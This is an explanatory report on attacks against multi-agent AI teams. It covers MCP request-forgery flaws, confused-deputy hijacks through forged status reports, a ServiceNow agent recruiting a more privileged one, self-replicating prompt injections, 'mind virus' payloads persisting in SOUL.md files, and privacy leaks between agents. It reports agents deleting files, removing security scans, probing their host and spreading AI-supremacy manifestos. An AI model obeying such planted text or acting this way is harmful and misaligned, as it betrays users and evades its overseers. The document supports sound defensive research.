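Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Samuel Colvin, a volunteer maintainer of the protocol's Python components, recalls in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The risks in the protocol connecting AI to the digital world* (2025) that developers previously had to build all of an agent's tools from scratch. With MCP they can use tools that others built, but an agent may then depend on many different people to have written the necessary checks.

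Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the July 2026 revision leaves more of this work to developers and to the programs at each end of the connection. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, cautions that older servers may lag behind the protocol's repeated changes to those rules. But authentication only establishes who is calling, so a hijacked agent with a valid token still passes.

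### The same missing check in five tool servers

*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reported that a check was missing at stage 2. The independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found MCP servers that accepted a web address or path from an agent and sent a request to it without checking where it led. Whoever steered the agent could make the server contact machines inside the organisation's network, which an outsider normally can't reach. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery.

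Mohiuddin reported the flaw to Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang, and says that all five fixed it. Google's case is the best documented. Its public advisory credits Mohiuddin, rates the flaw 8.0 out of 10 and lists versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0 of its database toolbox as affected. At JPMorgan, according to Mohiuddin, one tool checked addresses against an approved list while a related tool fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the component from an Amazon project, but the mistake didn't come from there, because Amazon's version never fetched an address supplied by the caller.

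Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural, and predicted that teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction, but they don't show how common the flaw is, because Mohiuddin went looking for it and the reports don't give the number of servers that passed. The fixes confirm only that the servers lacked a check, not that anyone had used an agent to exploit the gap.

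### Why permissions add up

In the applicant team, the agent that reads the database can't send anything, and the agent that sends messages can't open the database. This separation is less safe than it looks because the orchestrator passes text from the first agent to the second, so the team as a whole can read records and send messages. The team needs this ability to send Julie a summary, but an instruction planted in an applicant's record can reach the messaging agent the same way.

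The reach of a piece of untrusted text x can be written as a union of sets:

Reach(x) = ⋃ Pᵢ, for every agent i in I(x).

Pᵢ is the set of tool calls that agent i can make, and I(x) is the set of agents that x can influence. I(x) includes the agents that read x, the agents that read anything those agents write, and so on. For example, the database agent reads an applicant's record and replies to the orchestrator, which then instructs the messaging agent. The database agent's own tools allow only a query, but the record's reach also includes the Slack message and the email.

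The union is an upper limit because it includes every tool call the text might cause, however unlikely. An agent may well ignore the text or lose it in a summary. Credentials matter too, because a query tool can reach more with an administrator's rights than with a clerk's. The limit is still useful because a developer can work it out without guessing how a model will react to attacks that don't exist yet.

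The number of dangerous tool combinations can grow faster than the number of tools. If three agents on a team can read private data and two others can send messages outside, there are six reader-sender pairs through which data could leak, even though no single agent can do both. Adding a third sending agent raises the number of pairs to nine.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of agents with Android apps that combine their permissions. For example, an app that can read a user's Gmail credentials but has no internet access can pass them to an app that does. The apps collude on purpose, but a team of agents can combine permissions without colluding because passing text along is part of every agent's job.

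*Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, demonstrates the effect with a team built on Google's Agent Development Kit. A web agent visits three pages. The first plants a false user preference in its memory, the second contains medical records, and the third contains unfinished code. The web agent completes the code using the records and hands it to a second agent. That agent runs the code, which sends the records out of the system. The team combined private data, untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta".

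Another of the company's demonstrations shows why I(x) should include more than direct messages. Its code agent could create web pages, and its web agent could visit them. The web agent passed a planted instruction to the code agent, which then created a page that changed the web agent's stored preferences when the web agent visited it. A diagram of who messages whom would not have shown the route back through the web page.

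### Confused deputies in a team

An agent that uses its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them is a confused deputy. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a person or program and a resource. A confused deputy attack occurs when

(user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R,

and the agent uses the resource for the user anyway. In the paper's example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for administrative work and answers.

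That definition covers a dishonest user better than it covers planted text. In the *OMNI-LEAK* team described earlier, the employee who asked the innocent question was allowed to see the private table, but the attacker who wrote the planted instruction was not. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* defines the user as whoever started the task, in this case the employee, so the attack passes this particular test.

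A third case comes from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026). A user authorises an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text that asks for a payment. The orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without passing on the limit that the task was read-only. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays. Put side by side, the cases differ in who had the right to what:

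| Case | Person who started the run | Agent that acted | Writer of the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary question | No access | Has access | No access (the same person) |
| Private table | Has access | Has access | No access |
| Invoice payment | Approved reading only | Can pay | No authority |

A check that compares the first person's rights with the agent's would catch the salary question. It would catch the payment only if the read-only limit carried over in the handoff, and it would never catch the private table. In all three cases, the person who wrote the instruction lacks authority, but most systems don't reliably record who wrote it.

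Ji and colleagues instead define privilege escalation by the task. For a request q, T(q) is the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it, and an agent escalates its privileges if it takes an action τ that is not in T(q). Actions include tool calls and messages to other agents. The arguments count too, so if T(q) includes only sending the summary to Julie, using the same tool to send it to a stranger is an escalation.

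This definition covers both planted-text cases. It is also very strict, since an agent that makes one harmless but unnecessary query has technically escalated its privileges. The researchers assume that agents exceed the task only when an attacker prompts them, which the previous section gives good reason to doubt. A larger problem is that nobody gives the software a list of T(q). "Send Julie a summary of the applicants" doesn't specify which applicants to include or how much detail to give, so the team has to infer this from text that an attacker may have partly written.

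Ji and colleagues use their model to list the ways an attack can enter:

- a malicious user's own request;
- the result of a tool call;
- a passage retrieved from a document store;
- a message from another agent;
- an agent from a third party, whose system prompt the attacker wrote.

The last two exist only in teams. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies three further differences from the confused deputies of older software. An agent's decision depends on a prompt and on chance, so a request that fails once may succeed the next time. Authority is spread over people, operators, sub-agents and services. And the attacker's request arrives inside a document or an email, so a program that inspects only explicit commands won't find it.

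*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that one agent can confuse another only if the system allows delegation and the receiving agent treats the request as approved. The second condition often holds by default. *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (2026) describes agents that accept instructions or summaries from one another without verifying the sender's authority, so a forged message from a low-privilege agent can trigger an action by a more powerful one.

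In another variant, an agent that lacks a permission creates a new agent that has it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that this requires agents to be able to start sub-agents, as many coding products now allow. In such a system, I(x) has to include agents that don't exist yet. The paper also describes orphaned agents, which keep running after someone has stopped their supervisor. Shutting down a hijacked orchestrator may therefore leave its sub-agents working on the attacker's task.

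The damage from a hijack depends on what each agent is allowed to do. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists over-broad authority as a separate threat because it lets a compromised sub-agent do harm well beyond its own task. One example is a finance agent that only needs to look up invoices but also holds a payment credential.

### How a false report hijacks a team

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov tested this kind of attack on three of the frameworks described earlier, AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. Their attacker has no access to the agents or their models and controls only some content, such as a web page or a file. The user is honest and makes an ordinary request that leads the team to read that content. The attack succeeds if the team runs the attacker's code on the user's machine.

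The attack exploits the reliance on status reports described earlier, and in outline it works like this:

1. The user asks for help with a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to an agent that reads files.
2. The file contains text that imitates a status report, such as an error message. In effect, it tells the team that the task can't continue until another agent has taken some further step.
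3. The reading agent passes this on, as it would pass on a real error.
4. The orchestrator treats the report as information about the run and assigns the step to an agent that can execute code.
5. That agent receives a normal instruction from its own orchestrator and carries it out.

The reading agent here has no tool for running code and never tries to run any. It honestly reports what it found, and the orchestrator responds as it would to a real error. The attack exploits the division of labour between the agents, and each agent can stay within its role throughout.

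The researchers also tried known forms of prompt injection, which simply tell the agent to do something else, and these almost never worked. Triedman and colleagues conclude that a team can be open to hijacking even if none of its agents is susceptible to direct or indirect injection. A developer could therefore test each agent separately, find that it ignores planted commands, and wrongly conclude that the connected team is safe.

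The forged reports succeeded far more often. The study tested four models from 2024, with ten trials of each variant of the attack and 60 runs for each combination of model and set-up. When Magentic-One, AutoGen's most elaborate design, read a malicious web page, the attack succeeded in 58%, 88%, 88% and 33% of runs for the four models, an average of 67%.

The March 2025 version of the paper gives that average as 58%, but it appears to have swapped AutoGen's averages for web pages with those for local files. The averages recalculated from each model's results are 67%, 70% and 77% for web pages and 58%, 64% and 58% for local files across AutoGen's three set-ups. With this correction, web pages look more dangerous than local files, rather than the reverse, but the attack succeeded more than half the time on average with either.

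With 60 runs, each model's rate has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, and more if repeated trials of one variant tend to give similar results. The gap between 33% and 88% is too large to be chance, so the choice of model mattered a great deal. The gaps between AutoGen's set-ups are too small to guide the choice of design.

In some runs, the team carried out the harmful action even though one agent had refused to take part. In a related failure, the CrewAI coding agent described earlier wrote warnings into malicious code and then reported success. The orchestrator receives a refusal as another report of a failed step. If it is designed to recover from failed steps, it may reword the instruction or try another agent, unless the system marks a refusal on safety grounds as a reason to stop.

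These rates are out of date because developers have replaced all four models, and newer ones resist some of these attacks better, as the section on defences explains. The researchers also wrote the malicious content themselves, so the rates measure how often a prepared attack worked in a test, not how often teams encounter one in use. The tested teams also included an agent that could run code, which is about the most dangerous tool available. The applicant team has no such agent, so the same attack could at worst misuse its query, Slack and email tools, though that would still be bad for the applicants.

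Four months later, Trail of Bits reproduced the attack on Google's kit, which was not among the three frameworks in the study. In the simplest version, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the page's content leads the web agent to delegate to the code agent, which runs the attacker's program. These working demonstrations add evidence that the weakness isn't limited to one framework, but Trail of Bits didn't publish success rates.

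One of these demonstrations also defeated a safety check. The web agent had a tool that used a model to inspect text from web pages, but the attacker put the instruction in the web address, which the tool didn't inspect. In a team, malicious text can also come from users, memory and other agents, so checking one agent's input is not enough to block it.

### One agent recruits another at ServiceNow

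The clearest example from a commercial product comes from Now Assist, the AI platform of the business-software company ServiceNow. Aaron Costello, then head of security research at AppOmni, found that an attacker could make a harmless-looking agent recruit a more powerful one (The Hacker News, November 2025).

Now Assist has a feature called agent discovery. If an agent can't complete a task alone, the software looks for another agent on the same team that can. Costello set up an agent that reads and summarises support tickets and another that can read, create and change records. He then created an account that could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's. The test went as follows:

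1. The low-privilege user opened a ticket. Its description contained an instruction to copy the contents of a confidential ticket into this one, with the help of other agents if necessary.
2. An administrator asked the summarising agent to deal with the new ticket.
3. That agent read the instruction but had no means of changing records, so the software found the record-managing agent.
4. The second agent ran with the administrator's rights. It read the confidential ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's.
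5. The low-privilege user opened their own ticket and read the result.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on the whole time. The access rules also worked as designed, stopping the low-privilege user from opening the confidential ticket and letting the administrator's agent open it. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a malicious user the administrator role and to send data out by email. AppOmni concluded that the possible damage depends on the tools held by all the agents on the team, which is close to the union rule above.

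ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News that it was "expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options". By default, the available models supported discovery, agents published to the same channel joined the same team, and each new agent was discoverable. An administrator who installed one more agent could therefore increase the number of agents that an untrusted ticket could affect, without deciding that the agents should work together.

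The attack works only if the agents' tools run without a person approving each action, and it's unclear how many customers had set up powerful tools that way. AppOmni reported no victims. It also has a commercial interest in the problem, having announced a product on November 19, 2025 that monitors and blocks such attacks on Now Assist (AppOmni, 2025). But the step-by-step account and ServiceNow's confirmation make the finding credible.

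### Borrowed powers in other products

An attacker can also use one tool's description to make an agent misuse another tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs. An agent had access to a genuine WhatsApp tool and a second tool that supposedly supplied a random fact each day. The second tool's server later changed its description to include instructions for using WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to the attacker's number. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and never had to approve the malicious tool's actions. Because the agent's context contains every tool's description, text from one supplier could change how the agent used another supplier's tool.

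PECB, a certification body, describes a demonstration in which the attacker controlled a remote agent. This agent talked with a financial assistant over several turns, adapted its instructions to the answers, and got the assistant to buy shares without the user's knowledge or approval. The user saw only the assistant's final reply. Such an agent is more useful to an attacker than a planted document because it can reword its instructions when the first attempt fails.

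Some of these attacks involve no persuasion. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Manifold Security found that other browser extensions could exploit Anthropic's Claude for Chrome. The product waits for the user to click before it starts one of nine built-in tasks, but it didn't check that the click was real, so another extension could forge one and have Claude read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking. This is a confused deputy attack with a single agent. A better-trained model wouldn't have prevented it, because the fault was in the ordinary software that decides when the model has the user's permission.

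Mohiuddin's October 2026 report extends the argument to connected agents. *ИИ-агенты научились заражать друг друга командами через доверительные связи MCP* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes chains in which a planted instruction enters one component and is passed on as a routine request from a trusted agent. The receiving agent may check it less strictly than outside input. Mohiuddin calls this "protocol pivoting" because the attacker enters through one protocol, such as the one that connects agents, and then uses capabilities available through another, such as MCP.

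The mechanism is plausible, and it matches what happened inside a single product at ServiceNow. There is less evidence for chains across protocols than the list of fixes might suggest. Google's patch fixed a flaw in one server. The report's other catalogued flaw, in a data-export server from the security company Rapid7, let an attacker insert data into a database query and scored only 2.7 out of 10 for severity. Either flaw could be the last step in such a chain, but neither patch shows that the earlier steps would work.

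### Attempts outside the laboratory

In all the hijackings described above, researchers attacked their own systems or test accounts. Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. According to SmarterArticles, the security company Check Point recorded roughly five times as many indirect prompt injections in May 2026 as in March, and these made up nearly 1% of all the prompts it observed.

That is a lot of attempts if the detector is right, but detecting an attempt doesn't mean it succeeded. A rise over two months could also partly reflect better detection or a change in whose traffic the company sees. The figure doesn't separate teams from single agents, so it can't show how often text that one agent read led another to act.

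Harm to real users from one agent using another's permissions therefore remains poorly documented, perhaps partly because it is hard to detect. In the ServiceNow test, the system's records would show an administrator's agent reading one ticket and updating another, both of which it was allowed to do.

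## How instructions and beliefs spread from agent to agent

In the ServiceNow test, a planted instruction went from one agent to a second and stopped there. An instruction can also include a command to pass it on to other agents. It then spreads like a computer worm, a program that sends copies of itself from machine to machine, and can reach agents the attacker cannot contact.

### Three routes from one agent to the next

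Suppose that Julie, who gets the applicant summaries on Slack, has an assistant agent that reads incoming messages. An applicant's text could reach that assistant in three ways:

- Copying by software: the company stores applicants' records word for word in a database that Julie's assistant also searches. The software adds any matching record to the assistant's context, whatever the other agents made of it.
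- Obedience: the record contains an instruction to quote it in full in every summary. The orchestrator complies, and the assistant reads the same instruction.
- Persuasion: the record argues that the company should hire only self-taught engineers. The orchestrator adopts this view and recommends it to Julie in its own words.

In 2024, researchers showed that planted instructions can spread through stored text and through messages between agents. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi built Morris II, a worm named after one that spread across the internet in 1988, which attacks email assistants that look up old messages when they write new ones. The assistant's software stored an incoming email containing the attacker's text and later put it back into the model's context. The text reached the next person's assistant only if the model repeated it in its reply. In Lee and Tiwari's Prompt Infection, the planted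 instruction told each agent to repeat it to the next, so it could spread through a team that only exchanged messages.

The two routes overlap, and *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) groups both attacks with those that spread through stored text. It also describes a 2025 attack by Yu and colleagues that made models repeat a string as soon as they read it. The attack spread well but left the agents unable to do other work, so an attacker could have done little with them.

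### OpenAI's self-replicating prompt injections

More recent models can also obey instructions to repeat an attack. OpenAI described several cases on September 25, 2026, in "Self-replicating prompt injections exist", a post on its alignment blog. The attacks came out of work with GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models so that the company can fix them before wider release (OpenAI, *GPT‑Red*, 2026). In June, OpenAI was using GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6 to resist attacks. An attack had to make an agent do something for the attacker and also repeat the injection where others could read it.

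*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) describes several attacks on agents. In the simplest, a user asked an agent to answer an email and book a training session. Hidden text in the email told the agent to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message. The agent did both, so its reply carried the hidden text to the recipient. In another case, a fake system warning in a dataset led an agent to delete a folder of reports and copy the attack into a file. A third agent removed a security scan from a build script. In a longer attack on Slack, a series of messages gradually drew the agent away from the user's task until it messaged people the attacker had chosen and reposted the injection.

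According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), in the email and file cases the attacker and the target both ran on versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In the Slack case the target was GPT-5.5, and another instance of GPT-5.5, running in the Codex harness, found the attack.

All the tool calls were simulated, and OpenAI knows of no real incident. Cross points out that the published examples show one agent reproducing the injection, not a chain of agents infecting each other. They are good evidence that this first step is possible, but they don't show how often it works or whether a second agent would also obey it.

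According to 杨 (2026) in *OpenAI 上线新站披露多起智能体失控事件*, OpenAI said it published the finding because the type of attack was new. The basic idea goes back at least to the 2024 work, but the new part is that an automated attacker found such attacks against much more recent models. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals when it trains new models, and expects those models to resist it better.

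### Six coding agents and one planted idea

Persuasion requires more of the receiving agent, which has to adopt an idea and then argue for it. Papadopoulos and colleagues define a "mind virus" as an idea or goal that leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They tested whether a mind virus could take over a software project.

The project had six agents with 30 turns each. Five took coding tasks from a common queue, worked in the same folders and could message each other. The sixth could only send messages, and its system prompt gave it an ideology to spread. Two of the ideologies, protecting whales and taking AI welfare seriously, were mostly benign. The other two, the global dominance of one country (China, America or Germany) and the supremacy of AI over humans, were harmful.

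The researchers didn't know what would make a prompt spread, so they had Kimi K2.5, an open model, search for effective ones. It wrote variations on a set of prompts, and each variation ran in four trials and received a score for how far the idea spread. Kimi K2.5 then used the scores to rework the prompts. This cycle usually ran for nine generations.

The researchers used each agent's private memory file to decide whether the agent was infected. On the last turn, the software warned the agent that its context was about to disappear and told it to write down what was important to it. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3. Only a 3, which meant that the agent clearly advocated the ideology, counted as an infection.

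The idea of AI supremacy spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B, but not among those on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The benign ideas spread on a wider range of models. In one run on Haiku 4.5, the coding agents ended up designing software to translate whale sounds and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email.

Gemini 3 Flash agents that adopted a belief in AI supremacy abandoned their tasks, wrote manifestos and edited a startup file so that the message would reappear. Most of this was harmless, and an agent sent network requests to probe its host system in only one of 20 trials. But the agents often discussed converting or excluding agents that did not share the belief, including in conversations between two agents that had both started without it.

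In all of these results, the seeded agent could message the other five directly. In a second topology, it could message only one agent, which could message the rest. Infection rates were low because the idea usually failed to spread from that agent to the others. This may be partly because the search had rewarded prompts only for spreading in the first topology.

Checking agents' memory files is a reasonable test for infection, but it can miss some cases. DeepSeek V3.2 agents didn't write the AI welfare idea into their memory files, so they counted as uninfected regardless of what they had told other agents. The researchers think this was mainly due to the agents' limited ability. An agent could also pass on an idea without adopting it, and the next agent might still adopt it. The test can also give false positives. After 30 turns of messages about whales, an agent told to save what matters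 may write about whales and never act on it again. The researchers tried judging the transcripts and questioning the agents afterwards, but found both methods noisier.

### A chain of agents with wiped contexts

Another experiment tested whether an idea still affects an agent after the agent's context is cleared. Two agents with separate computers met for a session of ten turns each. The software then cleared their contexts and kept only their files. Each agent had a file called SOUL.md that held its standing instructions. The agent could edit this file, and the software inserted it into the system prompt at the start of every session. The researchers modelled this setup on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent.

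In one experiment, a payload was planted in the first agent's SOUL.md, and that agent was paired with several new agents. Those that became infected were then paired with the next batch, for up to ten hops.

Ideologies tended to change as each agent retold them in its own words and mixed them with its existing instructions. In one chain, a message about the importance of American technology turned into one about the agents' dependence on Linux and a type of processor. The infection rate didn't fall as the ideology faded, so agents were still passing on messages that had lost most of the original point.

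The researchers had Kimi K2.5 search again, this time with two-hop chains as the test. The payloads that lasted best contained instructions to copy the text word for word. Persuasion therefore survived many hops largely because agents followed those instructions. An agent had to be persuaded once, and exact copying preserved the message after that.

Exact copying worked even better for payloads that asked for an action. The researchers tried four:

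- creating a text file that advertises a cryptocurrency;
- secretly changing a programming tool so that it marks every file a developer saves to the project's history;
- deleting files from a user's home directory;
- downloading and running an install script from an unknown source.

All four payloads spread over five hops on both Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, usually by presenting the action as useful. The deletion payload, for example, described the files as rubbish left by a previous user. A fifth payload, designed to steal secrets, failed on Haiku 4.5 and had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

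How well an infected agent spread the payload depended heavily on where it had saved it:

| Where the agent saved the payload | Share of infected agents | Infected the next agent | Failed to pass it on | Next agent did not accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOUL.md | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Another file | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Agents that saved the payload elsewhere mostly overlooked or dismissed it when they next started. This fits the earlier finding that agents give text more authority when their software loads it as instructions. Stopping agents from editing their own standing instructions would therefore remove the most effective way for these payloads to persist.

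In a longer test of 20 hops, all four payloads survived, and some changed along the way. A few of the changed versions infected new agents more often than the originals did. One gained a line crediting a named agent, which made the text look more trustworthy.

The choice of model mattered here too. Sonnet 4.6 refused even when the researchers put the payload into its own instructions, and warned the other agent instead. GPT-5.4, which had resisted AI supremacy in the coding project, was about as easy to infect with the action payloads as Haiku 4.5. A model's resistance to an openly harmful ideology therefore does not reliably predict how it will respond to a harmful action that sounds like maintenance.

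### A short warning

The most effective defence was one paragraph added to an agent's instructions. It described mind viruses as patterns of thought or goals that try to spread, and told the agent not to comply if someone asked it to do something and pass the request on. In the chain, this stopped the action payloads completely. The warned agent often persuaded the infected one to remove the payload from its file.

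Papadopoulos and colleagues then searched for payloads that would work despite the warning. They tested more than 150 over 15 generations on Haiku 4.5, and none spread past the first hop. The best one they report, which made its request to spread much less obvious, infected one agent about 5% of the time.

That is strong evidence that the warning works against this kind of attack, in which the request to spread has to be explicit. It is weaker evidence that a warning would stop an idea that spreads without such a request. The researchers cite work by Weckbecker and colleagues in which apparently harmless conversations, containing specially chosen words, shifted other agents' preferences for certain animals. A warned agent would have no request to recognise in those conversations. A stronger attacker might also get a model to ignore all its instructions, including the warning.

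An orchestrator that took the warning literally might also refuse to delegate, since many teams rely on agents to pass on instructions. The experiments measured how far payloads spread, but not how often warned agents turned down legitimate requests.

Other conditions helped less. Agents with coding tasks were harder to infect than idle ones, mainly because an infected agent focused on its task and failed to pass the payload on. Agents also trusted messages less when the software identified the setting as a social network for agents. A colourful personality, such as a pirate's, gave no real protection.

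### When a spread grows and when it dies out

Whether an instruction keeps spreading depends on how many new agents each infected agent infects on average:

R = k × p.

Here k is the number of agents that each infected agent contacts, and p is the chance that a contacted agent adopts the instruction and can then pass it on. Each round of infections tends to be smaller than the last if R is below 1, and larger if R is above 1 and enough agents are still uninfected.

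As an illustration, if each agent has five contacts and a 0.1 chance of infecting each, R is 0.5. One infected agent then leads to an average of 0.5 new infections in the first round and about 0.03 in the fifth, so the spread dies out. If the chance rises to 0.3, R is 1.5 and the fifth round averages about 7.6 new infections. Even when R is above 1, the spread can die out by chance. With R at 1.5 in this example, the first agent infects nobody in about 17% of cases (0.7^5).

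Papadopoulos and colleagues state the same threshold as 1/p contacts, where p is the chance that an infected agent infects its partner. In their chain, an agent with the payload in SOUL.md infected its partner 55% of the time, so it would need about two contacts for the spread to grow. An agent with the payload in another file would need about six. Rates may be lower among real agents, because the agents in the chain had little else to do and each pair had ten turns to talk.

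Shared files raise k. If 40 agents load the same file when they start, one planted entry reaches all 40. A chance of 0.1, which was too low with five contacts, now gives an average of four infections. But if those four write the instruction back into the same file, they only reach the same 40 agents. The instruction spreads further only if some of them also write to another group's files or send messages outside their own group.

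Stored text outlasts a run, so the owner has to clean the shared file as well as the four agents' contexts. In a larger network, the owners may have to clean most infected agents at once, because a few that remain infected can reinfect the others.

### How serious the risk is now

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that mind viruses are a real but currently limited risk. They take substantial resources to build, often fail on other models, and are easy to stop with a warning. Attackers often don't need them either, since controlling one coding agent on a shared machine may already give access to everything on it.

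Evidence from a real network supports this. The researchers searched posts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, up to March 18, 2026. They found about 2,000 posts that tried to start something like a mind virus, but no clear case of one spreading from agent to agent. The most prominent attempt asked agents to post in a particular forum and include the same request in their posts. Seven accounts, probably run by one person, wrote most of the resulting posts. Some other agents joined in, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did.

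The search started from keywords for explicit requests to spread, so it would have missed subtler ideas. But the researchers also failed to spread a payload beyond the first agent on a local copy of Moltbook, where other posts distracted the agents and diluted the message. They had some success only when they used an install script to do the copying. The script overwrote the SOUL.md of an agent that ran it, and that agent's posts then got the next Gemini 3 Flash agent to run the script about 60% of the time. The rate was about 5% for GPT-5.4, and the attack failed on Haiku 4.5.

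The conclusion seems right for the attacks and models in the study, but stronger attacks were probably possible. The basic search for payloads never found a deletion payload that spread on Haiku 4.5, but Claude Code found one when the researchers had it read the transcripts and revise one payload at a time. An attacker with a purpose-built system like GPT-Red might do even better.

An attacker also has more reason to spread an instruction when agents have different permissions. In a company, the only agent that can approve payments may take messages only from two or three internal agents, so an attacker would have to go through one of them. In the experiments, multi-hop attacks were hard in the coding project and much easier in the chain, so it is unclear how hard one would be in such a company.

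### One stubborn agent

An attacker can also sway a group without getting any other agent to pass on a message. idw's *When Stubbornness Becomes a Security Problem* (2026) describes research by Samira Abedini and colleagues at CISPA, a German information security research centre. In their example, agents from several companies make a decision together in an open network. One company sets up its agent to argue for the same position in every round, whatever the others say. The company doesn't take over the other agents or change their instructions.

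The researchers describe what happens with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists use to study how people influence each other's opinions. In its standard form, each agent's opinion x changes from one round to the next like this:

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t) + (1 − λᵢ) xᵢ(0).

The sum is a weighted average of the opinions agent i hears, where wᵢⱼ is agent j's influence on agent i. λᵢ is how open agent i is to the others, from 0 (completely stubborn) to 1. The remaining weight, 1 − λᵢ, stays on its initial opinion xᵢ(0).

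Suppose three agents rate some unsafe code from 0 (certainly unsafe) to 1 (certainly safe). The attacker's agent always gives 1. The two honest reviewers start at 0, have an openness of 0.8 and give equal weight to the other two agents. Both honest reviewers move to 0.40 after one round and 0.56 after two, and eventually settle at about 0.67. If a reviewer approves code once its opinion passes 0.5, the group correctly rejects the code after one round but approves it after two.

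With an openness of 0.5, the honest reviewers would settle at 0.33 and reject the code. Adding reviewers also helps, but five honest reviewers with an openness of 0.8 would still settle at 0.44, even though the attacker's agent is only one of six. If the honest reviewers gave no weight to their initial opinions, they would all come to agree with the attacker, however many there were.

idw reports that the model described the researchers' experiments with language-model agents surprisingly well. It gives developers something to measure before an attack, namely how far each agent moves when others disagree with it. But an agent that never moves is no use in a discussion, and the earlier studies of conformity suggest that openness varies a lot between models. The warning about mind viruses probably wouldn't help here, because the stubborn agent never asks anyone to pass its view on.

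## How private information leaks through a team

A team can give away private information even if no attacker has planted an instruction or tried to persuade its agents. An agent writing a thorough message may include a detail the recipient shouldn't have. Whether sharing a detail counts as a leak depends on what it is, who receives it and why.

### Contextual integrity

In 2004 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. It holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was shared. The theory describes a flow by who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the terms on which it is passed on.

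Suppose an applicant tells the company about a health condition to get an accessible interview room. The messaging agent can properly tell the person who books the rooms. If it includes the same sentence in the summary for Julie, who helps choose between applicants, it violates the applicant's privacy because the recipient and the purpose have changed. Both messages contain the same fact, so a rule that labels the fact "secret" or "not secret" would either block both or allow both.

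Message roles in a model's context indicate how much authority a piece of text has, but not who may know what is in it. When a database agent returns a person's record, a health note can appear next to their years of experience. The model has to work out who may learn each fact and write accordingly.

A model can correctly track who knows a secret and still reveal it. In *Can LLMs Keep a Secret?*, Mireshghallah, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested models on 270 short stories in which one person confides in a second, who could later help a third by revealing the secret. Although the prompt told the model to consider privacy norms, GPT-4 revealed the secret at least once in ten attempts in 22% of the stories. It made mistakes about who knew the secret in only 4%. ChatGPT revealed the secret in 93%. In just over half of the ChatGPT failures that the researchers examined, the model acknowledged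 the need for privacy in its written reasoning before revealing the secret.

### Four kinds of leak

A team has more places than a single chatbot where a fact can reach the wrong reader:

- The final answer: the orchestrator tells the manager something the manager shouldn't know.
- Messages between agents: the database agent returns whole records when the task needs only names and experience. Shared memory belongs here too.
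- Tool arguments and logs: an agent puts the health note into a search query, or the software stores it in a record of the run.
- Combination: two agents each reveal a harmless fact, and the facts together identify someone.

In the applicant team, the manager's final answer only confirms that the summary was sent. The text Julie receives is an argument in a call to the Slack tool. A privacy check on the final answer would therefore miss any private information in the Slack message.

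### Does a team leak more than one agent?

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of two, a coordinator and a worker, on 1,000 invented tasks in healthcare, finance, law and business. A typical task came with 29 private fields, and the agents needed three of them. Five models attempted each task in both set-ups, giving 4,979 usable pairs of runs. The table shows the share of runs in which at least one field leaked.

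| Where the researchers looked | Single agent | Team of two |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | – | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | – | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The team leaked less than the single agent in its final answers but more overall. The researchers acknowledge that the team's more structured prompts may partly explain the lower leakage in final answers. The higher overall leakage is partly due to the design of the comparison, since a single agent has no other agents to message. A single agent does have tool calls and logs, but the comparison left these out for both set-ups.

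In 41.7% of all runs, private data leaked inside the team but did not appear in the final answer. El Yagoubi and colleagues describe this as the share of violations that a check on outputs would miss, but that share is about 61% when only the runs with a leak are counted.

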